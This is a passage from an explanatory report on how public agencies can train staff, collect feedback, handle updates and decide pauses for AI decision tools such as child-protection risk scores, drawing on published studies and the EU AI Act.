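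Early failures also lowered students' trust in the tool. It fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly over the next ten correct ones, but never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. In this experiment the lower trust was useful, because students checked slightly more of the readings without taking significantly longer. At an agency where staff already ignore the tool, a training session full of failures could make that problem worse.

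*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students still accepted wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail, but it is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless. The experiments better support the conclusion that warnings alone are weak, because every student in both experiments had received one.

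### Teaching staff where the tool fails

A caseworker who has seen a tool fail still needs to know which other cases it is likely to get wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag designed training that tries to teach this with examples. The trainee answers a question with the AI's help, then finds out whether her answer and the AI's were right. Next she sees what similar examples have in common and writes down when to trust the AI on questions of that kind.

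The training was tested on online workers who answered questions about written passages. About half of the trainees correctly worked out where the AI failed, and those trainees performed better. The difference may overstate the effect of the training, since people who spot a pattern quickly may also be better at answering the questions. The result still suggests that trainers shouldn't leave everyone to find the pattern alone.

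In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too little or too much. A language model then described each group in plain words, and trainees learned the resulting rules from examples.

The comparison with what people already do is important, because the kinds of case where a tool is weakest aren't always the ones where training helps most. Suppose an office has 100 cases of each of these kinds, and staff choose at random which outputs to follow:

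| Kind of case | Tool right | Staff right alone | Outputs staff follow now | Right answers now | Right answers with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long file | 85 | 70 | 90% | 83.5 | 85 (always follow the tool) |
| Thin file | 55 | 75 | 50% | 65 | 75 (always ignore the tool) |

Teaching staff to ignore the tool on thin files would add ten correct answers, compared with only 1.5 from teaching them to follow it on long files. If staff already ignored the tool on thin files, that training would add none, however poorly the tool performed on those files.

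In a task where people looked for traffic lights in noisy photographs, training raised accuracy by 5.2 percent compared with no training. In a multiple-choice quiz, training had no effect, and showing untrained people a recommendation about whether to rely on the AI made them perform worse.

One possible reason is that people could easily recognise the kinds of photograph the rules described, but not the kinds of quiz question. A screener could apply the rule "Don't rely on a low score if the family moved to the county last month" in seconds. With "Don't rely on it for complex families", she would have to guess which families count as complex.

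### Practice in child protection screening

Practising hotline decisions is harder than practising on traffic light photographs, because experts may disagree about the right answer. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) therefore set a different goal, "critical use", which they define as a person's ability to weigh an AI prediction against information that she has and the model lacks.

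In a randomised online experiment, novices practised child maltreatment screening with AI predictions, at a faster pace than real work and with no family at risk. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. The novices' written reasons show that they used the story of the case, which the model didn't have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

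This is encouraging because new staff could otherwise need months of real cases to develop the same habits. But experienced workers aren't necessarily right when they disagree with the tool, and a course that teaches novices to imitate them could also pass on their mistakes about it. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that Allegheny's senior screeners compensated for faulty scores better than newer ones did.

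These training experiments tested students, online workers and novices. Gosciak and colleagues' 2026 experiment recruited working caseworkers, but it tested a chatbot's suggestions and didn't train anyone to judge them. An agency that introduces such a course should therefore test its own staff before and after.

### A sample session with ten past cases

*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) sketches two exercises for Allegheny's staff. In one, workers use the tool's predictions to make decisions on real past cases and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the tool's score and find out how close they were. The researchers recommend deciding first what staff should be able to do after training, then how to test it, and finally what to teach.

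The following session combines those exercises with ideas from the other experiments. It is an illustration and not a tested course. Five screeners and a trainer spend about 90 minutes on ten reports that are more than two years old, with names and identifying details changed. For each report:

1. Each screener reads the report and file as they stood on the day, then privately writes down a decision and the main reason for it.
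2. She guesses the score.
3. The trainer shows the score, and she writes down a final decision.
4. The trainer explains what happened to the family and how the agency knows.
5. If anyone disagreed with the tool, the group discusses what the screener knew that the tool didn't, and what the tool had picked up that she had missed.
6. Each screener writes one sentence about when to rely on the tool more or less, and the trainer compares it with the tool's record on similar cases.

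The first three steps take about five minutes per case, which leaves 40 minutes for discussing disagreements. The trainer chooses the cases so that staff see several kinds of success and failure:

| Number of cases | What happened | What staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | High score, and the child needed protection | The tool can support a correct concern |
| 2 | Low score, and the child was safe | Most low scores are unremarkable |
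| 1 | High score caused by a relative who had no contact with the child | Check whose records raised the score |
| 1 | Low score for a toddler with a new injury and a thin file | A low score is no evidence about the injury |
| 1 | High score for a teenager who missed school and later entered care | A correct forecast may not call for an investigation |
| 1 | High score that staff dismissed, although neglect had been building for years | The history can reveal what one report doesn't |
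| 1 | Low score because the software had failed to link the family's records | Open the original file |
| 1 | Report closed, with nothing known afterwards | Sometimes nobody finds out who was right |

The cases in this set are much harder than those staff see on an ordinary day. If the trainer doesn't say so, staff could leave thinking that the tool is wrong in every third or fourth case. She should give the tool's true error rate for each kind of case and say how often each kind comes up. A few weeks later, she could test staff on ten new cases without telling them which ones the tool gets wrong.

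### Why the outcome can be the wrong answer

The fourth step is risky because a later removal from home doesn't show whether the original decision was right. When the tool predicts only a stand-in for what the worker has to decide, scoring her decisions against it can penalise good judgement.

In the earlier example of 100 reports, 20 children are in danger now, a court will remove 20 within two years, and ten children are in both groups. If a trainer marked trainees against removals, a trainee who always copied a tool that predicted removal perfectly would score 100 out of 100, while one who correctly identified every child in danger would score only 80. The trainer would mark the second trainee wrong on the ten children who were in danger but were not removed, and on the ten who were removed but were not in danger at the time of the report.

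Kawakami and colleagues make the same criticism of existing performance measures and want staff to help choose better ones. The existing measures use the tool's own prediction target, which implies that workers should learn to act as the tool would. Before a training session, experienced reviewers could agree on what a screener should have done with the information she had that day. The trainer could then reveal the outcome as additional information rather than as the correct answer.

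Trainees can also read too much into the outcome of one case. If a teenager enters care because his mother goes to prison 18 months after the report, the group may decide that the warning signs were obvious. The trainer can ask what in the file at the time of the report pointed to that outcome. If nothing did, the lesson is that chance also affects outcomes.

### Confidence figures

On-screen information can give staff some of the same help as training in spotting the tool's errors during real work. One example is a confidence figure, which estimates the chance that the tool's output is correct. The figure is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the outputs marked 80 percent are right. Many models are overconfident, so a tool might be right only 70 percent of the time when it shows 90 percent confidence.

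Staff can easily confuse a risk score with the tool's confidence in that score. If the tool forecasts a 35 percent chance of removal for a family with only two records, the screen would need to show separately how far staff can trust that forecast.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether confidence figures help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: the figures helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but this wasn't enough to improve the decisions people and the model made together. The person also had to know something that could make up for the model's errors. If a nurse and a tool tend to be wrong about the same patients, telling her that the tool's confidence is low doesn't give her a better answer.

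Nizri and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people respond differently to well-calibrated figures. Participants saw rain forecasts or predictions of whether a borrower would repay a loan. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity.

Some participants saw figures that the researchers had adjusted for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The researchers used this formula, where *p* is the probability shown and *w(p)* is how large it seems:

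$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}$$

At γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for American participants, a stated 90 percent feels like about 79 percent, and a stated 5 percent feels like about 11 percent. The researchers showed people higher figures for likely events and lower ones for unlikely events, so that the probabilities people perceived would be closer to the actual ones.

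People's decisions followed the model's predictions most closely when the researchers had not only calibrated the figures but also adjusted them. Yet participants reported about the same level of trust whichever figures they saw, which is more evidence that surveys can miss changes in behaviour.

An agency should be very reluctant to copy the adjustment. Following a prediction more closely helps only if the prediction is reliable enough to justify it. A screen that shows 90 percent when the developer's best estimate is 80 would also be hard to defend to a family's lawyer, and staff who found out would have good reason to distrust every other number on it. Another method changes a model's displayed confidence to steer people towards or away from relying on it, and Mozannar and colleagues similarly object that this is deliberately misleading.

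### Why explanations can make wrong outputs more convincing

Developers often explain a tool's output in the hope that staff will notice bad reasoning, but the results have been disappointing. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice no more often when it came with an explanation.

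*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. The experiments covered many tasks and dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so a better design might still help in a particular job.

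Explanations fail partly because a wrong output can have a reasonable-sounding explanation. Suppose a score of 18 is too high, and the screen lists four earlier reports, a parent's addiction treatment and a stay in foster care. If all three facts are true, a screener can confirm them and still not know whether the tool gave them the right weight for this family.

The Sibyl study shows what screeners like about such lists. Sibyl is a set of screens added to Larimer County's risk score. The main screen lists the facts that raised or lowered the score, with a bar showing the size of each effect. The bars come from SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a child's prediction and the average prediction among the facts the model used. If the average chance of removal were 8 percent and this child's were 20, the bars would add up to 12 points. Earlier reports might add nine points, the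 child's age five, and another fact might subtract two.

Thirteen screeners used Sibyl to complete 73 case analyses, which paired real allegations with artificial family data. They found the list of facts helpful in 92 percent of the analyses, a screen showing how the model had performed on past cases helpful in 21 percent, and a screen that let them change facts and recalculate the score helpful in 16 percent. None of them found the model's general ranking of its most important facts helpful during a case, though some had earlier said it could be useful in training.

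But Zytek and colleagues didn't measure whether the screeners made better decisions, so "helpful" doesn't mean that they did. When screeners explained why they trusted a prediction, the most common reason was that the score matched their own view (ten answers). Another eight answers mentioned in general terms that the screen had shown risk and protective factors. Screeners could trust an inaccurate model for either reason.

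The lists could also be confusing. The model treated two parents' missing dates of birth as a strong sign of lower risk, but one screener couldn't imagine how that could be protective. The bar correctly showed what the model had done, but she could easily have read it as a claim about what keeps children safe. Screeners also struggled with overlapping facts, such as a child's exact age and age group, and with lists of more than 400 items. The researchers combined the overlapping facts and showed only the ten largest effects by default.

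### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation helps if it lets the worker find errors faster. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives a caseworker 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and she has an hour to check them. If finding the relevant rule in the manual takes her four minutes per answer, she can check 15 answers and will find two or three of the errors on average. If each answer links to the exact paragraph and a check takes 30 seconds, she can check all 100 in 50 minutes.

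The link has to lead to evidence, not just to more text from the chatbot. Its explanation of why a family qualifies for food stamps takes time to read and may repeat the original mistake. The text of the rule can show that the chatbot used last year's income limit. The Home Office's interview summaries lacked such links.

Workers can't check a risk score this way, because they can't look up in a manual whether a child will enter care. A list of the facts behind a score can still expose some errors. It could show an Allegheny screener that a jailed father's records had raised the score, or that the software had found no history for a family with a long case file. She could compare the list with what she already knows, but it wouldn't help her judge whether the model should have added five points or two for an earlier report.

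The agency can test any proposed explanation by showing staff 20 outputs it knows to be wrong and 20 it knows to be right, with the explanation included for half of each. The explanation is useful if it leads staff to reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting many more of the right ones. If they accept more of both, it is only persuading them to agree with the tool.

### Making the worker decide first

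Some designs change when the worker sees the AI's output, not the output itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that asked people to decide before seeing the AI's answer, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. They call this approach cognitive forcing. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

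The ratings matter because busy staff find ways around steps they dislike. A screener who has to enter a first decision on every report can enter "investigate" each time and consider the report only after the score appears.

Having staff decide before they see the tool's score is meant to reduce over-reliance, so it would do little for teams like Douglas County's, which already decided first and rarely changed their minds. A team could even lose the benefit that Larimer's may have gained from seeing the score before their discussion.

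As a compromise, each member of a hotline team could privately write down a first view in one sentence before the team opens the score and starts its discussion. Changing that view would be less embarrassing because nobody would have defended it aloud. An agency could test this order against its current one by assigning families at random. Until an agency has done so, the case for deciding before seeing the score is strongest in training, where the extra minute doesn't delay any family's case and the trainer needs the first answer anyway.

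### Should staff know how the score works?

This training requires an agency to tell staff more about the tool than some designers want them to know. Allegheny's designers withheld details to stop screeners from manipulating the score, as Wisconsin's caseworkers did with CANS.

But secrecy is a weak defence, because staff who want a particular score can learn from colleagues or by trial and error how to get it. Secrecy also leaves staff who only want to read the score correctly to guess what it means, sometimes wrongly.

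The dispute is easier to settle if the agency considers each piece of information separately.

| What the agency could tell staff | Use to someone who wants a particular score | Use to someone who wants to read the score correctly |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool predicts and what data it lacks | Almost none | High |
| Error rates by kind of case | Almost none | High |
| Which facts raise or lower scores | Some | High |
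| Which facts moved this family's score | Some | High, especially if a record is wrong |
| A screen that recalculates the score when facts change | High | Limited during a case, higher in training |

There is no good reason to hide the information in the first two rows. Knowing that a tool predicts removal, or that it does badly on files that contain little information, doesn't help anyone raise or lower a score.

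In the middle rows, the trade-off depends on who supplies the data. Disclosure is riskier for a tool like CANS, which relies on staff's own answers, than for a hotline tool that draws on government records. A hotline screener can still leave a relative off the report, but the agency can look for this by comparing a sample of reports with the household records. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of Allegheny's tool, also co-wrote the Sibyl paper, so even a designer of these tools has been willing to explore showing screeners the facts behind a score.

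Sibyl's recalculation screen deserves the most caution. It let users change up to four facts at a time and see the new score, which is what someone would need to manipulate the tool. Screeners worried instead that colleagues would read it as advice about how to make a child safer. If the score falls when a user removes a parent's addiction treatment from the list, that doesn't mean the parent should stop treatment. Screeners thought the screen would be more useful to supervisors reviewing decisions afterwards. It would also suit the ten-case session, where staff could test their guesses about the tool without changing any family's score.

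## Feedback, correction and staff influence over the tool

Training can teach a screener to open the original file when a low score looks wrong. But if the score was low because the software failed to link the family's records, the next family whose records aren't linked will also get a low score. The fault will remain until someone reports it to a person who can fix it.

Agencies and frontline staff therefore need to tell each other what they learn about the tool. An agency can find out things that a single worker can't, such as what happened to families after a decision, which faults the developers have found, and when a new version replaced the old one. Workers notice things that the tool's maintainers can't see in their data, such as which relatives on a report never see the child. Without this exchange, staff keep whatever beliefs about the tool they formed years ago, and maintainers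 tend to assume that it is working.

### Why Allegheny's staff stopped reporting problems

When Allegheny's staff override the high-risk protocol, they explain why in a text box. The designers meant the box partly for reporting scores that looked wrong, but Kawakami and colleagues found that staff didn't know whether anybody used what they wrote. One supervisor usually got no sign that anyone had read the explanations, and another worker said "there's no point" in giving feedback.

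Getting a reply could be worse than getting none, because screeners and supervisors described some replies as unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one of them said. In this worker's experience, the people replying explained why the score was right and didn't consider that staff might have seen something the algorithm had missed. Some staff gave up reporting problems. They also discussed the tool's behaviour critically with each other less often, so the office was losing its informal way of spotting faults too.

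These are the staff's own accounts, and the score may well have been right in many of the cases they complained about. But a correct reply can still fail to address the complaint. If a screener objects that a score counts a relative who has no contact with the child, telling her that the score reflects that relative's records doesn't help.

The county did act on at least one request. In 2018 it added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to reflect what the caller had reported. Yet when Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 13 staff about three years later, four were unsure whether the allegation made much difference or believed that it didn't. Some staff didn't know that the county had listened, and workers who never hear about a change have no reason to think that asking for another is worth their time.

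### A monthly review cycle

An agency could avoid both failures with a routine like this one, which is a proposal and not a tested procedure:

1. **Log.** A worker who disagrees with the tool picks a reason from a short list and adds a sentence if she wants to. This should take about 30 seconds. She can also log a disagreement when she followed the tool anyway.
2. **Sample.** The agency draws cases at random, including some where the worker and the tool agreed. Two experienced reviewers who don't maintain the tool judge each case on what the worker knew at the time, before they see the score or her decision.
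3. **Sort.** The reviewers then look at the tool's output and decide what went wrong.
4. **Reply.** They tell the worker what they found and what will happen next.
5. **Change.** The maintainers correct the tool, or managers correct the guidance on using it.
6. **Publish.** Staff get the tool's latest error rates for each kind of case.

In the third step, the reviewers put each disagreement into one of three groups. A *tool error* means the tool mishandled information it had or should have had, such as records it failed to link. *Missing information* means the worker knew something the tool never receives. A *worker error* means the tool's output suited the case better than the worker's decision did, for instance because she overlooked a pattern in earlier reports. The groups need different remedies, since software engineers can repair a broken link between databases but not a screener's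 habit of ignoring old reports.

Managers shouldn't use the log in meetings about how often staff override the tool. If they did, a worker who already felt watched would have a good reason to log nothing.

### An illustrative month

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports in a month and its tool marks each one "investigate" or "close". Staff record 160 disagreements with the tool. Reviewers examine 60 of these and 60 cases where staff and the tool agreed, split equally between families with short files and families with long ones. Suppose also that the reviewers reach a verdict on every case, which real reviewers wouldn't. All the figures are invented.

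| | Thin files | Long files |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 700 |
| Disagreements logged | 60 | 100 |
| Disagreements reviewed | 30 | 30 |
| Tool error | 12 | 3 |
| Missing information | 6 | 9 |
| Worker error | 12 | 18 |
| Agreements reviewed | 30 | 30 |
| Tool and worker both wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated wrong outputs in the month | 60 | 60 |
| Estimated error rate | 20% | 9% |

To estimate the error rate for thin files, the agency starts with the disagreements. The tool was wrong in 18 of the 30 that reviewers examined (12 tool errors and 6 cases of missing information), which suggests it was wrong in about 36 of all 60. It was also wrong in 3 of the 30 agreements they examined, which suggests about 24 of the other 240 reports. The estimated total is 60 wrong outputs in 300 reports, or 20 percent. The same method gives 60 in 700 for long files.

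An agency that reviewed only complaints would have missed an estimated 44 of the month's 120 wrong outputs, because the workers had made the same mistakes as the tool and did not object.

The estimates are rough. Three errors in a sample of 30 agreements could mean anywhere from about 5 to 64 errors among all 240, so the agency should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions from a small change.

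The individual cases are useful straight away, though. If eight of the 12 tool errors on thin files involved families who had recently moved from another county, the maintainers can check how the software searches for those families' records. If six of the nine long-file cases with missing information involved a relative who had no contact with the child, the agency can tell staff to ask about contact before they rely on a high score. Trainers can use the 18 worker errors on long files as practice cases.

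Half of the 60 reviewed disagreements were worker errors, so half of the replies would tell staff that the tool was right. Allegheny's staff resented replies like that. Staff would probably accept them more easily from reviewers who had judged the case before seeing the score, and who admitted in the other half of their replies that the tool had been wrong. A useful reply would also be specific: "You were right that the father has no contact with her. The tool can't record that yet. We have asked for a way to mark it, and will tell you by 1 December whether we're getting one."

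Logging 160 disagreements takes staff 80 minutes in total, but reviewing the 120 cases takes 40 hours if each reviewer spends ten minutes on each case. Nobody reviews the other 100 logged disagreements. Workers who logged those should at least get the month's findings, and anyone who thinks a child is in danger should go straight to a supervisor instead of waiting for the sample.

### Why trust has to start again after an update

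A worker's trust in a tool comes from her experience with a particular version. When the developers replace that version, some of what she learned becomes wrong, even if the new one is better.

Suppose an office handles equal numbers of long files and thin ones, and staff working alone are right on about 70 percent of each. The old version of the tool is right on 90 percent of long files and 60 percent of thin ones. Staff have learned to follow it on long files and ignore it on thin ones. The new version is right on 85 percent of long files and 80 percent of thin ones, so its average accuracy rises from 75 to 82.5 percent.

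| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on long files | 90% (follow tool) | 85% (follow tool) | 85% (follow tool) |
| Right on thin files | 70% (ignore tool) | 70% (ignore tool) | 80% (follow tool) |
| Average | 80% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

If nobody tells staff what has changed, their decisions get worse after the tool gets better.

An update can also change what the displayed score means. When Allegheny County dropped its forecast of repeat reports, the displayed score of a family with a 19 on that forecast and a 14 on the placement forecast would have fallen from 19 to 14, even if the family's records had not changed. A screener who remembered the 19 could have concluded that the family had become safer.

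A tool's reliability can change without an update if the mix of cases changes. The imaginary hotline's tool was wrong in 12 percent of its reports overall. If thin files rose from 300 to 700 in every 1,000, perhaps because many families had moved into the area, the error rate would rise to about 17 percent, although the tool was no worse at either kind of case. A worker might reasonably feel that the tool had got worse. She would need the separate error rates for each kind of case to see that she should be more careful with newcomers and could carry on as before with everyone else.

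Before an update, the agency can run both versions on a few hundred recent cases and show staff the ones where the output changes most. Staff need to know which of their old rules of thumb no longer work, which helps them more than a list of technical improvements. The log should record which version produced each output. Otherwise, errors the developers have already corrected will count against the new version, and the old version's successes will make new faults harder to see.

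### What to tell staff when a tool has a fault

Allegheny's screeners made up for many faulty scores without knowing about the software fault behind them, but an agency shouldn't rely on that. As soon as it knows which cases a fault might affect, it should tell staff, even if nobody has found the cause. A notice might read:

> Between 3 March and 20 April, the tool failed to find records for some families who had moved here from another county. Most of their scores were too low. Until we confirm the repair, search for earlier records yourself before you close a report on a family that moved here in the past two years. We are rechecking 85 closed reports and will contact you if one of them was yours.

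The notice tells staff whether the error makes scores too high or too low. A notice that said only "Some scores may be inaccurate" would leave a screener unsure whether to worry about a high score or a low one. The actual notice also covers decisions staff have already made, because fixing the software doesn't help a child whose report they closed in March.

Keeping quiet about a fault is riskier than announcing it. Staff who discover the fault for themselves will wonder what else the agency hasn't told them, and until then they will go on trusting scores that they shouldn't. Managers may reasonably worry that an announcement will make staff distrust the tool in general, since students in the spacecraft simulation were slow to regain trust after seeing the aid fail. Some loss of trust is probably unavoidable, but a notice that identifies the affected cases gives staff less reason to doubt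 the other scores.

### When having a say changes nothing

People accept an algorithm more readily if they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between using their own forecasts and using an algorithm's. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. How far they could adjust the algorithm's forecasts made little difference to their choice.

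This finding is encouraging for an agency whose staff ignore a good tool, but a tiny amount of control might also make staff more willing to use a bad one. The participants did better because the algorithm forecast more accurately than they did. If it had been less accurate, using it more would have hurt their results. An agency could let screeners move a score up or down by one point, see acceptance rise, and never learn that the tool was failing on files with little information.

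Consultation meetings can also leave staff feeling respected and more willing to use a tool without changing the tool. How much real influence staff have depends largely on which decisions are still open when the agency asks them. If the agency has signed the contract and the developers have chosen what the tool will predict, staff can comment on the colour of the score but not on whether the tool predicts something they need to know.

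Kawakami and colleagues describe a project in which Holten Møller and co-authors brought job placement caseworkers, data scientists and developers together in design workshops. The data scientists were intent on predicting each person's risk of long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of help. A survey conducted after the risk score was finished would have come too late to reveal that disagreement.

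Grimon and Mills report that workers in Larimer County helped design the tool the county later used, were receptive to it, and knew what information it included and left out. Their trial also found signs that the tool made children safer. But it randomized access to the scores, not participation in the design, so it can't show that the workers' contribution caused the benefit. The Sibyl study, in the same county, found that staff participation didn't ensure that everyone understood the scores or knew what to do with a particular one, such as a 14.

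Staff influence can also make a tool worse. Workers who dislike high scores for families with long histories might ask the developers to give history less weight, although it helps to predict removal. The developers can test such a request on past cases before they agree to it. Suppose the change would correct 12 wrong outputs in 1,000 but introduce 30 new ones. They should refuse and show staff the numbers. If it would correct 30 and introduce 12, staff have improved the tool. (If staff object to predicting removal in the first place, this test won't settle the argument, because it uses removal as the right answer.)

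An agency can tell which kind of influence staff have by recording each request they make, the decision on it, the reason for that decision, and the tool's error rates before and after any change. If acceptance has risen but the record contains no changes to the tool, the consultation has probably only made staff more comfortable.

### How few British civil servants get asked

*Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports a survey of 2,067 British civil servants conducted in August and September 2025. All were members of the FDA, a trade union for public service managers and professionals. Only 29 percent said they had been consulted about AI tools at work, while 66 percent wanted more say in how their department adopted AI.

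Some who had attended meetings about it thought the meetings were for show. One said that in sessions with line managers "the decision has already been made" and the discussion paid "lip service" to engagement. Another mentioned colleagues "going back to a human approach" after their department had introduced new tools in a hurry.

The survey can't show how often agencies consult caseworkers or call screeners, because most of the respondents have different jobs. The union also supported the research and has an interest in consultation, though the Fabian Society, the think tank that published it, had editorial independence. The gap between 29 and 66 percent is still large enough to take seriously.

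Among respondents who explained how they wanted to be involved, 83 percent hoped to help find practical uses for AI, and only 3 percent rejected the government's plans outright. But some were wary of long consultations. One didn't want to join a working group that took more time than necessary from the job, so a 30-second log would suit that person much better than a committee.

Many staff may have worries about AI that they can't yet connect to a particular mistake. Of the 1,087 respondents who described their concerns, only 3 percent gave specific examples of things that had gone wrong, mostly mistakes that nobody had caught in time. Otto and Donaghy recommend digital channels where staff can report problems with particular AI systems, which would help departments collect such examples without waiting for a survey.

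### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives agencies some duties towards the staff who use these tools, but most of those duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

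| Subject | What the agency must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI | Already in force |
| Human oversight | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
| Informing workers | Tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace | 2 December 2027 |
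| Suspending use | Stop using a system that it has reason to think may present a risk, and report the problem | 2 December 2027 |

The dates in the last three rows apply to the fields that Cuatrecasas lists. The duties in those rows come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the obligations of organisations that use high-risk systems.

The European Union used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this literacy rule, partly because it was a burden on smaller firms. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", so an agency has to make an effort but doesn't have to guarantee the result. An agency might therefore comply by running a three-hour session that some caseworkers forget, even though this wouldn't teach them to recognise when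 the tool is wrong.

The duty to inform workers is also limited. It covers workers who "will be subject to" a system, which clearly includes someone whose shifts or performance ratings come from software, but less clearly includes a caseworker who uses a tool to make decisions about other people. Even where the duty applies, an employer can meet it by announcing the tool, without asking anyone's opinion. Countries can give workers stronger protection, including through collective agreements, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

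### Who can switch the tool off

Reporting errors is of little use if nobody who reads the reports can stop the tool. Finland's innovation team kept its inaccurate benefits tool going. The people who build or champion a tool shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether it has failed. An agency could give a senior manager outside the project the power to stop the tool, and let staff representatives demand a decision within a set time, for example five working days.

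The agency should agree in advance on what evidence would justify a pause. For example, it could review 30 randomly chosen thin-file reports each month and hide the score for thin files if the tool was wrong in nine or more. A tool with a steady error rate of 20 percent would reach nine by chance in about one month in eight. If the rule required nine or more in two months running, a given pair of months would trigger a needless pause only about once in 60. But after a serious fault, such as a summary tool inventing suicidal thoughts, the agency should pause the tool immediately and investigate afterwards, rather than wait for a second month.

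A pause can be partial. If the tool fails on families who have just moved to the area, the hotline can hide their scores and keep showing the rest. This gives staff a clear instruction instead of a vague warning, and gives the maintainers time to fix the fault.

Whether to withdraw a tool permanently depends on what would replace it. Suppose staff can show from the log that the tool is wrong on 20 percent of thin files. If staff are wrong on 30 percent without it, withdrawing it could harm more families than it protects, and the agency would do better to keep it and teach staff which scores to question. If staff are wrong on 25 percent with the tool and 15 percent without it, the agency should withdraw it for those files, however accurate the tool is on its own. To make that comparison, the agency needs recent decisions that staff made without the tool, and it has to collect them while the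 tool is still running.
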